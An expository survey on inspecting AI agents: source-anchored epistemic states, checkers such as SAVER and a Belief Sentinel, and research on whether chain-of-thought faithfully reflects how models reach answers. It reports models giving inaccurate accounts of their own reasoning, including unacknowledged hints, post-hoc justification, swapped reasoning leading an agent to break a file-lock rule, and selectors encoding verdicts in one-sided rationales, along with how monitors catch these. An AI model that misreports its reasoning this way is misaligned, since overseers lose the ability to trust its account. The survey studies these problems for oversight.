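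Finally, the source may change. Suppose the council later puts a corrected report at the same address, with a final cost of £471,000 on page 7. The anchor still leads to a real page, but the page now contradicts the entry. A date and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) would let software detect the change, but to find out whether the agent made a mistake, the inspector needs a copy of the text the agent saw. With both versions, the inspector can judge separately whether the entry was justified at the time and whether it is still true.

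### How a guess comes to look like evidence

An anchor doesn't help if the system treats an entry as established before anyone has followed the anchor. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) describe a general version of this problem in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*. They define a claim's warrant as the observations behind it and the rules of inference that lead from them to the claim. A step adds warrant only if it brings in a new observation or an independently validated rule. Semantic laundering occurs when a weakly warranted claim passes through a trusted interface and the system treats it as strongly warranted, though no step has added warrant.

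Their main example is an agent that consults a "risk expert" tool. The tool is really a second language model, which replies "High risk". The software records the reply as a tool result, just as it would record a row from a database, and the agent then reasons from it as a fact. They argue that common agent designs can't rule this out, because they make three assumptions:

1. Text from the agent and text from its tools belong to the same type, and the system treats them as interchangeable.
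2. The system accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
3. The system gives each claim a status, such as "may assert" or "may assert conditionally", and text from a language model can influence that status.

When the agent makes a claim and asks the expert tool about it, the tool's opinion counts as an observation under the second assumption and can raise the claim's status under the third. One model's guess can then count as confirmation of another's, without any new information from the world. Romanchuk and Bondar call this the "Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing".

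The conclusion is narrower than its name suggests, because the proof uses a tool that wraps a language model. An agent whose only tools are databases could satisfy all three assumptions without circularity. The argument also depends on a strict definition of warrant, under which a second reading of the same page adds no warrant. But misreading is common, and a second reading may well catch it. The work is a position paper without experiments, so it shows that a design permits laundering but not how often laundering happens.

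The commit step, in which an agent adds an entry to its state, fits the definition of laundering when it turns "Probably Denholm" into "Denholm Ltd repaired the bridge". The agent has observed nothing new, but the claim now appears in a list of established facts. Committing a line from the minutes is different, because the warrant comes from the minutes and the anchor shows where to find it. But the same model writes both the statement and the anchor, so the anchor is only a claim of support until something other than that model's assertion confirms the link. A system that accepts an entry just because it has an anchor is still laundering.

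Romanchuk and Bondar propose labelling tools by what they produce: observations of the world, computations on those observations, or generated text. An epistemic state could similarly label its entries as observed, inferred or guessed. "Probably Denholm" would stay labelled as a guess, and e7 would be labelled as an inference, which needs checking. This would address premature commitment, provided the answering model takes the labels into account.

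But labels assigned by the model have the same weakness as the anchors. The model would probably have labelled e6 as observed, since it presented its own deduction as something found in the document. Under the strict scheme, even an accurate paraphrase is generated text. A more reliable design would have software copy the source passage, label only that copy as observed, and show the model's own statement next to it, labelled as an inference.

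### Withdrawing an entry

Recording the reasons for a belief also makes it possible to take the belief back. In *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a program that stored one or more justifications for each belief. A justification could list other beliefs that had to be "in", meaning currently held, and beliefs that had to be "out". For the footbridge, it might look like this:

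| Belief | Must be in | Must be out |
|---|---|---|
| The repair finished under budget | The budget was £460,000; the final cost was £452,000 | The £460,000 was also meant to cover the lighting |

If the agent learns that the budget included the lighting, the program marks "under budget" as out, along with any belief that has no justification without it. It keeps the withdrawn belief and its reasons in case circumstances change again. Doyle also required every argument not to rely on its own conclusion, so two beliefs couldn't justify each other. This prevents the circular justification that Romanchuk and Bondar describe, as long as the recorded justifications are accurate.

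The method would suit an epistemic state well, particularly when a source changes, but it works only if the recorded reasons are complete. In the ContextCam run, e7 depends on e1 but doesn't cite it, so withdrawing e1 would leave e7 in place. The programs Doyle had in mind could record a justification as they applied an explicit rule, whereas a language model generates its list of premises as more text, which may not match whatever produced the conclusion.

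### Checking before committing

Instead of withdrawing bad entries, a system can stop them from entering the state. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVER, which checks an agent's reasoning before the agent acts on it or stores it. The model first writes four versions of its reasoning in different styles, such as starting from assumptions or from evidence. SAVER picks two that differ in structure and audits each step for six faults, including missing assumptions, unjustified inferences and circular reasoning. It then edits only the faulty steps and audits again, for up to ten rounds. In one example, SAVER rejected a guess that an arena seated 3,700 people and replaced it with a figure from a source.

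The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA:

| Method | Answers exactly right, % | Reasoning with no detected fault, % | Faulty steps, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 38.3 | 24.9 | 27.4 |
| Debate between several agents | 43.1 | 36.7 | 23.9 |
| SAVER without auditing | 43.8 | 42.7 | 26.7 |
| SAVER without repair | 44.0 | 33.7 | 37.6 |
| Complete SAVER | 43.7 | 81.4 | 9.1 |

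SAVER's auditing and repair roughly doubled the share of fault-free reasoning but didn't improve the answers. The increase is less impressive than it looks because Yuan and colleagues scored every method with the same auditing procedure that SAVER uses to repair its reasoning. SAVER keeps editing until its reasoning passes the audit, so it should score well on that audit. A better test would have people compare the final reasoning with the sources.

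*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose belief updates are checked against what it observes. The agent records objects, their conditions and the relations between them, with a source and a confidence level for each condition and relation. After every action, it drafts an update. A component called the Belief Sentinel looks for contradictions within the draft, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for conflicts with the latest observation or earlier evidence. It reports these problems to the agent, which revises and commits the draft itself, and so decides whether to accept corrections to its own mistakes.

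Removing this validation lowered the success rate in all twelve comparisons:

| Tasks | Qwen3.7-Plus | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 88.8 → 73.9 | 94.0 → 91.8 | 97.0 → 94.8 |
| Long tasks with digital tools (LOCA-Bench) | 56.4 → 44.6 | 74.3 → 67.4 | 70.9 → 62.7 |
| Diagnosing software failures (RCA-100) | 38.8 → 31.1 | 51.5 → 48.5 | 49.5 → 47.6 |
| Medical diagnosis (ClinDiag) | 45.0 → 44.5 | 54.8 → 54.5 | 52.2 → 51.5 |

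Some of these drops are tiny, such as the three tasks out of 134 for Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 on the household tasks. But the consistent direction of the drops, and the larger losses on LOCA-Bench, suggest that the checks help. They also use many more tokens. For Qwen3.7-Plus on software failures, the complete system used 1.8 million tokens per case, compared with 1.16 million without validation and 0.36 million for an agent that only kept its history.

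The Sentinel may improve answers more than SAVER's auditor does because new observations keep arriving that can expose errors. The tasks and models also differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Both systems use the same underlying model to write and to check. To see why that matters, suppose an agent gets 10% of its entries wrong and a checker misses a fifth of the errors. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the reason for each error, 2% of the entries are wrong and get through. Now suppose that half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, and that it misses all of those. The share that gets through rises to

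$$0.10 \times (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2) = 0.06$$

or 6%. The medical results may show something like this. Luo and colleagues found that many wrong diagnoses came after the agent had received correct information but lacked the medical knowledge to interpret it. A checker built on the same model probably lacks that knowledge too.

A separate call to the same model can be partly independent if it sees the entry and the source passage but not the trace. It won't inherit a mistake that came from an old guess or a distracting search result, though it may misread the passage in the same way. A different model would share fewer blind spots, but probably still some.

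Ordinary software can check only a few things, but it is the most independent checker of them. It can confirm that page 7 exists, that the agent opened it before writing the entry, and that "£452,000" appears there, so it would catch an entry that gave the cost as £542,000. A person or a model still has to read the footnote to notice that the entry leaves out the lighting.

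## Whether written reasoning shows how the model reached its answer

Checking entries against their sources can show that an answer has support, but an inspector may also want to know how the agent reached it. The full trace seems to have an advantage here, because it contains the model's written reasoning. Suppose that just before answering, the agent in the footbridge run had written, "The budget was £460,000 and the final cost was £452,000, so the work stayed within budget." This may not be a record of how the model decided, although it is natural to read it as one.

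### What faithfulness means

Faithfulness is how closely a written account reflects what produced the answer. Suppose the completion report also calls the repair a success, and that word alone would have led the model to answer "within budget", whatever the two figures were. The sentence about the figures would then be unfaithful, and a reader could not tell this from its wording.

The sentence would still be correct, since both figures and the comparison are right. It would also be plausible (readers would find it convincing) and legible (they could follow it). If the model instead misread the cost as £542,000 and concluded that the work went over budget, its reasoning would be wrong but faithful.

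*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) describes two ways reasoning can be unfaithful. In post-hoc reasoning, the model writes steps to justify an answer it has already chosen. In a spurious reasoning chain, the steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer.

An inspector can judge correctness from the sources, and plausibility and legibility by reading. Faithfulness is harder because it depends on what the model would have answered in other circumstances, and a trace records only one set of circumstances. Researchers therefore run the model again with something changed, or look at what happens inside it:

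| Test | What the researcher does | Sign of faithful reasoning | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting a hint | Adds a clue that changes the answer | The reasoning acknowledges the clue | Every influence except the planted one |
| Deleting or corrupting steps | Removes or damages the reasoning | The answer changes | Reasoning that the model followed but didn't need |
| Swapping | Inserts reasoning written for another case | The answer follows the inserted reasoning | Whatever shaped the reasoning in the first place |
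| Comparing with internal activity | Records the numbers the network computes as it writes | The activity matches the text | Kinds of unfaithfulness absent from the examples used to build the detector |

### Planting a hint

Most of the current debate starts from Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), which tested whether two models acknowledge hints that have changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites these figures and extends the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The procedure has four steps:

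1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. For these cases only, a judge reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the influenced cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was barely related to model size. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost double its earlier figure. However, Young used more explicit hints and a judge with a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the hosting service may have updated the model, so the increase doesn't show that its reasoning became more faithful.

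The choice of judge turns out to matter a great deal. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 influenced cases. A keyword search alone gave an acknowledgement rate of 74.4%. A keyword search followed by a panel of three language models for the remaining cases gave 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%. The table compares the last two:

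| Hint | Influenced cases | Keywords and panel, % | Claude Sonnet 4, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 88.4 | 79.4 |

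Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. A model may write "the professor says B" and then argue for B on other grounds. The keyword search counts the mention, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to accept only reasoning that depended on the hint. For the professor hint, 883 cases passed the keyword search but failed Claude's check, and only 2 did the reverse. The two methods also rank the models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 by one and seventh by the other. Young concludes that rates from studies with different judges aren't comparable. Neither method was checked against human labels, so we don't know which is more accurate.

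Some unacknowledged cases may not involve the hint, because models sometimes change their answers by chance. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so the chance rate is unknown, but a sixth type of hint gives a rough estimate. It only moved the wrong answer to the first position, and the models switched to that answer in 186 of about 6,000 runs. If chance produced as many switches with the "earlier conversation" hint, it would explain 186 of that hint's 650 cases, and the acknowledgement rate among the rest could be as high as 50% instead of 35.5%. The correction would be much smaller for the other hints, which have more cases.

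Chance matters more when the hint points to the right answer. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports running Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 questions without hints. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. A test with correct hints could count all 16 as secret use of the hint. Newer designs guard against this. *CRoS* (2026) gives wrong hints on open-ended questions whose answers are hard to guess, and includes only questions the model answers correctly unaided.

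It also matters where the acknowledgement appears, because an operator might store the answer but not the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for hint-related keywords in the reasoning and the visible answer separately, using nearly the same set of cases:

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases, % |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4 |
| Reasoning only | 55.4 |
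| Answer only | 0.5 |
| Neither | 11.8 |

In an extreme case, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning contained the keywords 93% of the time, but none of its 819 answers did. This shows how much an inspector can lose when the operator keeps only the answers. The models weren't necessarily hiding anything, since the prompt told them to select one answer and didn't ask for an explanation. The 11.8% figure may also be too low, because the keywords include ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which could easily appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning.

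### Unfaithfulness without a planted hint

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the problem also occurs in normal use, where prompts don't usually contain a stranger's wrong answer. The test used 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. Exactly one answer in each pair has to be yes.

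In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the locations of the Ajay River in India and a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In the example Arcuschin and colleagues give, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Each piece of reasoning looks passable alone, so a reader needs both to see the inconsistency.

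Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched its general bias towards yes or no on that type of question. By this measure, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. A larger thinking budget made Claude slightly less faithful. It invented reasons for a yes or a no in some cases where, with the smaller budget, it had declined to answer for lack of information.

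The low rates are encouraging, but they don't mean that the remaining 99.96% of the reasoning was faithful. The test catches only one kind of inconsistency, and Arcuschin and colleagues describe passing it as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Some reasoning that fails the test may also be faithful, because different wording may lead the model to recall different facts and reason from them. The researchers think this is unlikely to explain all the failures, partly because they could detect some of the bias inside the model before it began to reason.

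*Would this change your answer?* (2026) also looked for cases without planted hints. It found some reasoning that gave a false cause, and other reasoning that omitted important parts of the decision, so a reader couldn't have used it to predict the model's action.

### Is an omission unfaithful?

Hint tests show that the question can influence a model's answer directly, not only through the written reasoning. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes an early hint test from 2023 in these terms. This finding leaves open how much the reasoning still influences the answer.

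Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A network performs too many calculations at once for a few paragraphs to report them all. Reasoning that leaves out the hint might still accurately describe other things that led to the answer. They are replying partly to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using written reasoning also treat it as a way to interpret the model, and challenges that assumption.

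They took three small models whose reasoning failed the hint test at least 80% of the time and ran other tests on the failures. In one test, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it never acknowledged the hint.

Deletion tests can also mislead, because a capable model may follow its written reasoning and still be able to reach the same answer without it. The test then wrongly counts the reasoning as irrelevant. The title of an earlier paper, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, sums up this worry. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found that removing the reasoning shifted the answers of the more faithful of two models less, the opposite of what such a test assumes.

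Zaman and Srivastava's most informative test separates two routes by which a hint can act. Let x be the question without the hint and x_h the question with it. Let c and c_h be the reasoning that the model writes in each case, and p the probability it gives to the hinted answer. The direct and indirect effects are

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\left[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\right], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\right]$$

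where E denotes the average over questions. For an invented example, suppose p is 10% with neither the hint nor its effects on the reasoning. Adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning raises p to 40%, so the direct effect is 30 points. Leaving the hint out but inserting the reasoning written under its influence raises p to 35%, so the indirect effect is 25 points.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. The reasoning therefore influenced the answers, even though it didn't acknowledge the professor. Later runs with two larger models gave positive indirect effects in several settings, but Qwen3-32B's were negative when the hint was in the question's metadata.

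This is good evidence that the reasoning matters, but it is less useful to an inspector than it may seem. Suppose the councillor's guess leads the council's agent to write a one-sided case for Denholm Ltd, and that case leads it to answer "Denholm Ltd". The reasoning caused the answer, but an inspector reading it wouldn't learn that the guess caused the reasoning. The inspector lacks that fact whether we call the omission unfaithful or incomplete.

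Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning many times and measured how often at least one sample acknowledged the hint. With 16 samples and the professor hint, the figure was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. They take this to suggest that the models often leave the hint out for lack of space. But more samples always raise the chance of at least one acknowledgement, unless the model never acknowledges the hint. If the chance were the same for every question, 13% per sample would be enough to reach 89% with 16 samples. An inspector normally has only one trace from the run that produced the answer.

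Their automatic judge was also poor at recognizing acknowledgements. Only 36% of those it reported were genuine, and it found only 31% of the genuine ones. Their conclusions held when they repeated the deletion test, and another that removes knowledge of individual steps from the model, on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

### When the model needs to write its reasoning down

In its reply to the hint tests, METR expects written reasoning to be most informative when the model couldn't have managed the task without it. A model computes each token in one pass through its network, called a forward pass. If it can process a hint in a single pass, it doesn't have to write anything about it, and the hints in Anthropic's study were that easy. But when a task takes several dependent steps, writing down intermediate results helps the model complete it.

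To test this, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics problems they couldn't solve on their own, and clues of varying difficulty. One clue hid the answer in a line of code that adds 4,002 to the length of a sentence. All answers were whole numbers, so a correct one almost certainly came from the clue. Of the 21,272 runs where the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the main steps nor acknowledged using a clue.

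That is a very strong result, but the standard is more relaxed than usual. METR illustrates it with a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A model might write that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2 and then add 7. This passes because it includes the calculation, even though its account of where the numbers came from is false. The relaxed standard suits someone trying to detect a hidden plan, but not an inspector checking where the numbers came from.

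METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the reasoning without seeing the clue and decide whether the solver had used it. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. The solver often didn't acknowledge easy clues, but they left other signs in the text, and o3 still caught about 99% of the runs that used them.

How useful the detector is depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose 1% of 10,000 answers depend on a forbidden clue. The detector would flag about 99 of those 100 and about 376 of the other 9,900, so about one flag in five would be right. The flags would be a good way to choose answers for closer inspection, but a flag alone would not be enough to conclude that an agent had used a forbidden clue. Detection could also be harder in real conditions, since METR told the models to use the clues and took the honest runs from different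 prompts.

METR limits its argument to complex behaviour. It expects written reasoning to be much less reliable at revealing simple influences, such as agreeing with the user or taking a job applicant's race or sex into account. One run can include both complex behaviour and simple influences. If the council's agent had to add up 40 invoices, the written sums would probably be a real part of the calculation. But the agent doesn't need a long chain of steps to choose the completion report over a newspaper, so its stated reason for that choice deserves less confidence.

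### Swapping the reasoning

The studies so far mostly concern answers to questions. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested whether an agent's actions follow its reasoning. Their agent had to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. A background program occasionally locked or unlocked a file and announced which file had changed, but not its new status, so the agent had to work out the current status from the history, which always stayed in its context.

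They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start, and had the model reason about each. Then they gave it the history in which the file was locked, with the reasoning it had written for the other one. The table shows how often the agent moved the file when nothing had changed its status since the start:

| History and reasoning | Qwen3-8B, of 114 pairs | Qwen3.5-9B, of 104 pairs |
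|---|---|---|
| File locked, own reasoning | 0 | 0 |
| File unlocked, own reasoning | 45 | 41 |
| File locked, reasoning from the unlocked version | 43 | 41 |

With the swapped reasoning, the agents broke the rule almost as often as they had legitimately moved the unlocked file. When the reasoning stayed the same, changing the history changed the decision in at most two pairs. So the reasoning can largely determine an action, even when it conflicts with evidence in the same context. Similarly, in the earlier experiment, models that continued an old reasoning trace repeated its conclusion despite newer evidence against it.

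In a second set of pairs, where the file's status changed once before the decision, Qwen3-8B again followed the swapped reasoning, but the swap made little difference for Qwen3.5-9B. The evidence is also limited to two small models and a file system with only four files.

When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the explicit statements about the lock, the agent's move changed in just one pair. The agents seem to have followed the conclusion or plan in the reasoning rather than the stated fact. An inspector who finds a false statement in a trace therefore has no proof that it caused the action.

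Second, the reasoning written just before an action mattered most. When Qwen3-8B reasoned at every step, 1.4% to 2.3% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the lock rule, whether or not it had access to its earlier reasoning. Without any reasoning, 22.8% did. Earlier reasoning helped in episodes twice as long. Still, if an early note conflicts with the final reasoning, the final reasoning is probably the better guide to what the agent did.

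### Measuring dependence between steps

A long reasoning trace can be partly faithful, with some steps doing what they appear to do and others not. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measures this by comparing which earlier steps the text presents as needed to justify a later step with how much each earlier step changes the model's probabilities for that later step.

Suppose the agent's reasoning has three steps, in which it notes the budget, the final cost and the councillor's guess about Denholm Ltd. Only the first two support the answer "within budget". Write A for all the steps, S for those that support the answer, and R for the rest. As before, q is the question, Y the answer and I mutual information. The model's dependence on its reasoning then splits into two parts:

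$$I(Y; A \mid q) = I(Y; S \mid q) + I(Y; R \mid q, S)$$

The first part is the dependence that the text accounts for, and the second is the rest, such as a shift in the answer caused by the note about Denholm when the two figures are already known. If the parts were 0.6 and 0.2 bits, a quarter of the total dependence would be unfaithful. Liu and colleagues apply the same split to every step and add up the results.

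On mathematical problems and questions that combine several facts, the model's predictions were more uncertain when its answers depended more on unsupporting steps. But unfaithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right, so an inspector shouldn't treat a correct answer as evidence that the reasoning is faithful.

The method covers dependence between written steps. Every term in the formula takes the question as given, so the method could miss a hint in the question that changes the answer without appearing in any step. Hint tests check for this case, so the two methods are complementary.

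Examining a model's internal activity might reveal influences on its answer that its written reasoning leaves out. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector called VERITAS. For each layer of the network, VERITAS identifies the words that the layer's activity makes the model more likely to produce, and tracks how these words change as the reasoning proceeds. A simple classifier then learns to distinguish reasoning labelled faithful from reasoning labelled unfaithful.

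VERITAS averaged a balanced accuracy of about 0.74 over five datasets. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful cases, so guessing gives 0.5. A language model that read only the text averaged about 0.58 on reasoning by Qwen3. The internal activity evidently contains useful information, but a detector that is wrong about a quarter of the time can't settle a dispute about a particular answer. The benefit also may not extend to other tasks. In the counterfactual experiments of *Would this change your answer?*, interpretability tools added nothing to what the transcript already showed.

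### What an inspector can infer from a trace

Applied to the footbridge run, these results support some inferences and not others:

| What the inspector finds | Safe to infer | Not safe to infer |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning mentions the councillor's guess | The guess is worth testing as an influence | The guess decided the answer |
| The reasoning doesn't mention the guess | Very little | The guess had no effect |
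| The reasoning adds up 40 invoices step by step | The written sums probably helped to produce the total | The agent chose those invoices for the reasons it gives |
| The reasoning gives a reason for trusting the completion report | The model can produce such a reason | Without that reason, it would have decided differently |

The log of actions is the most reliable part of a trace, because ordinary software records it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) replays an agent's logged actions through a fixed program, which checks whether the agent established the necessary facts before making a change, such as issuing a refund, and whether it used the right tool and the exact amount. The program doesn't read the agent's reasoning, so unfaithful reasoning can't affect the result.

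An explicit decision in the reasoning is also fairly good evidence of what the agent went on to do. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) compared models' reasoning, stated decisions and moves in simulated poker. When the model put its decision in a marked field, the move contradicted it 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Extracting the decision from free text gave apparent contradiction rates of 22% to 26%, mostly because of extraction errors. The stated decision followed less reliably from the reasoning. When Claude Haiku 4.5 misapplied a rule it had stated, it erred on the cautious side 99.5% of the time, which suggests that something not in the rule influenced the decision.

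An inspector can test a stated reason the same way as a cited source, by changing a value in the input. If the agent claims to have answered "within budget" because the cost was £452,000, the inspector can change the figure to £472,000, which is over budget, throughout the stored input, remove the old reasoning, and run the model several times with each figure. If the model still answers "within budget" with the higher figure, the cost probably wasn't the reason. This test requires the complete input and access to the same model.

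With the strongest models, there may be less reasoning to inspect. According to *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026), closed systems hide their raw reasoning, so an operator who uses one can't store it. The paper used other means to get several such models to write out intermediate reasoning, and found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down only the crucial steps and worked out elementary ones internally. Comparing £452,000 with £460,000 is an elementary step, so such a model might not write it down.

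## What follows from letting the answer see only the state

A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what shaped its answer. State-only answering partly avoids this problem, because an inspector doesn't have to trust the model's account of what it relied on. The design limits what it could have relied on. In its strongest form, the argument has four steps:

1. The answering call receives only the question and the entries.
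2. So no other text from the run can affect the answer directly.
3. So the question and the entries are the complete textual grounds of the answer.
4. So anyone who inspects the entries is inspecting the reasons for the answer.

Step 1 is a fact about the software, and an operator can document it by saving the exact input to the final call, including any fixed instructions. Step 2 follows because the model keeps no memory between calls. Step 3 follows too, if "textual grounds" means all the text from the run that the answer could have drawn on. In the notation used earlier, the first three steps amount to

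$$I(H; y \mid q, E) = 0$$

Once we know the question and the state, the trace gives no further information about which answer the model will produce. This follows from the setup, so it holds for any model and we don't need to measure it.

Letting the answer see only the state also helps an inspector trace unsupported claims. Suppose the council's agent answers that Orrin & Sons finished under budget "despite a flood". No entry in the state mentions a flood, so the model must have made it up or remembered it from training. With trace-based answering, the detail could also have come from the newspaper cutting or anything else in the trace, and the inspector would have to search all of it.

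Step 4 doesn't follow. The entries limit which text could have influenced the answer, but they don't show what the model added from its training, how it used the entries, or why the agent chose them.

### What the model adds to the entries

When Zhang and colleagues cut SCOUT off from the document, it still answered roughly a fifth of the questions correctly. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, so training alone seems to account for only a small part of the full system's score. But these are averages, and training may provide much more information about a famous novel than about an obscure contract. Training also affects how the model reads the entries, since getting from the award to the repair takes general knowledge about contracts that no entry contains.

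The model may also compute something other than what the entries suggest. Two figures in the input don't prove that it compared them, just as a written comparison doesn't. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley set three conditions for faithful reasoning:

- The reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
- Given the reasoning, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer.
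- Changing the reasoning changes the answer.

If we treat the state as the reasoning and the trace as the prompt, state-only answering guarantees the condition about added information but not the other two. A model that ignored its state and answered "yes" to everything would still satisfy the equation above. The guarantee also doesn't cover the question, which the final call still receives. If a user writes "I assume it stayed within budget?", that assumption can affect the answer without passing through any entry in the state.

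### True facts chosen for a bad reason

The most serious objection concerns the word "directly" in step 2. The agent that writes the entries sees the whole trace. Suppose the newspaper cutting quotes a councillor who boasts that the council never overspends. The agent believes this and decides early on that the answer will be "within budget". It later records the two figures but leaves out the footnote about the lighting. Both entries are true, and both anchors lead to the right page. The boast has influenced the answer through what the agent left out, but it appears nowhere in the state. (In the ContextCam run, the agent went further and wrote its conclusion into the state.)

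Researchers encountered this problem years ago in rationale models, which classify text in two stages. A selector reads the whole text and picks out a few words, called the rationale, and a predictor then classifies the text from those words alone. Many researchers treated the rationale as the explanation because the predictor saw nothing else, which is essentially the four-step argument above. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, replied with a counterexample:

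1. A classifier reads a complete review and decides whether it is positive or negative.
2. The selector picks the first word if the verdict is positive and the first two words if it is negative.
3. The predictor learns to tell one word from two.

The predictor can match the classifier's accuracy, but the rationale explains nothing. A reader would soon notice this trick, so Zheng and colleagues changed the selector to pick the three most positive or three most negative words, depending on the classifier's verdict. This rationale looks reasonable, but the classifier still made the decision before the selector picked anything. A state full of true but one-sided entries would look reasonable in the same way.

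An experiment in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) suggests that trained systems can learn something like the cruder trick. The task was to tell whether a review praised or criticized a beer's appearance. One system predicted the verdict from the full review and gave this prediction to the selector, which picked about eight words. To see how much evidence the selector had left out, the researchers trained a separate predictor on the remaining words. A classifier given the full review was right 87.1% of the time.

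| How the system chose the words | Accuracy from the chosen words, % | Accuracy from the remaining words, % |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Selector that knows the predicted verdict | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Same selector, penalized for leaving useful words behind | 85.3 | 73.6 |

Without the penalty, the chosen words worked almost as well as the full review, but removing them hurt performance less than removing words at random. Removing the main evidence should have made the remaining words much less useful, as it did with the penalty. The selector was probably encoding the verdict in its choice of words. For example, from a review that compared a beer to swamp water, it picked ". looks", "no" and "no".

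The selector and predictor in this experiment trained together, so a code could develop between them. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that such joint training allows a selection to encode the prediction. An agent built on an off-the-shelf model has had no joint training in writing and reading its entries, so a private code seems unlikely. But Zhang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train open-weight models to both write the entries and answer from them. As described, the training rewards correct answers and doesn't specifically discourage a code. They report no sign of one, but they didn't look for it. One-sided selection can also happen without a code.

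It is also hard to learn from examples how a selector chooses. Zheng and colleagues replaced single words in film reviews with synonyms and kept only the cases where the prediction stayed the same. The selected rationale still changed in about 34% of cases for one model and 23% for another. They then showed ten of a model's real selections to graduate students who knew machine learning, and asked them to match further selections to sentences. The students got 45 of 80 right, which is close to guessing.

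A concept bottleneck model scores a photograph on named concepts, such as "yellow beak", and then identifies the bird from those scores alone. The scores can leak information beyond the concepts they are meant to measure. In a hypothetical example, 0.81 and 0.84 both mean "probably yellow", but the second stage might learn that 0.81 stands for one species and 0.84 for another. The extra digits then carry information unrelated to beaks. Rounding every score to yes or no removes most of this leakage but may reduce accuracy. An epistemic state can leak information in a similar way through the order of its entries, their wording and any confidence figures. A fixed format would reduce this leakage.

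*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) lists several of the many repairs researchers have tried for rationale models, but notes that these models still select poor rationales when built on pre-trained language models. According to *This Reads Like That* (2023), Jacovi and Goldberg suggested reversing the order, so that the model first classifies the full text and then collects words until those words alone lead to the same prediction. An agent could similarly answer from its trace and then write a state that reproduces the answer. Readers would know that the state was a justification written afterwards, but the answer would lose its protection from contamination.

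### Making the answer depend on the record

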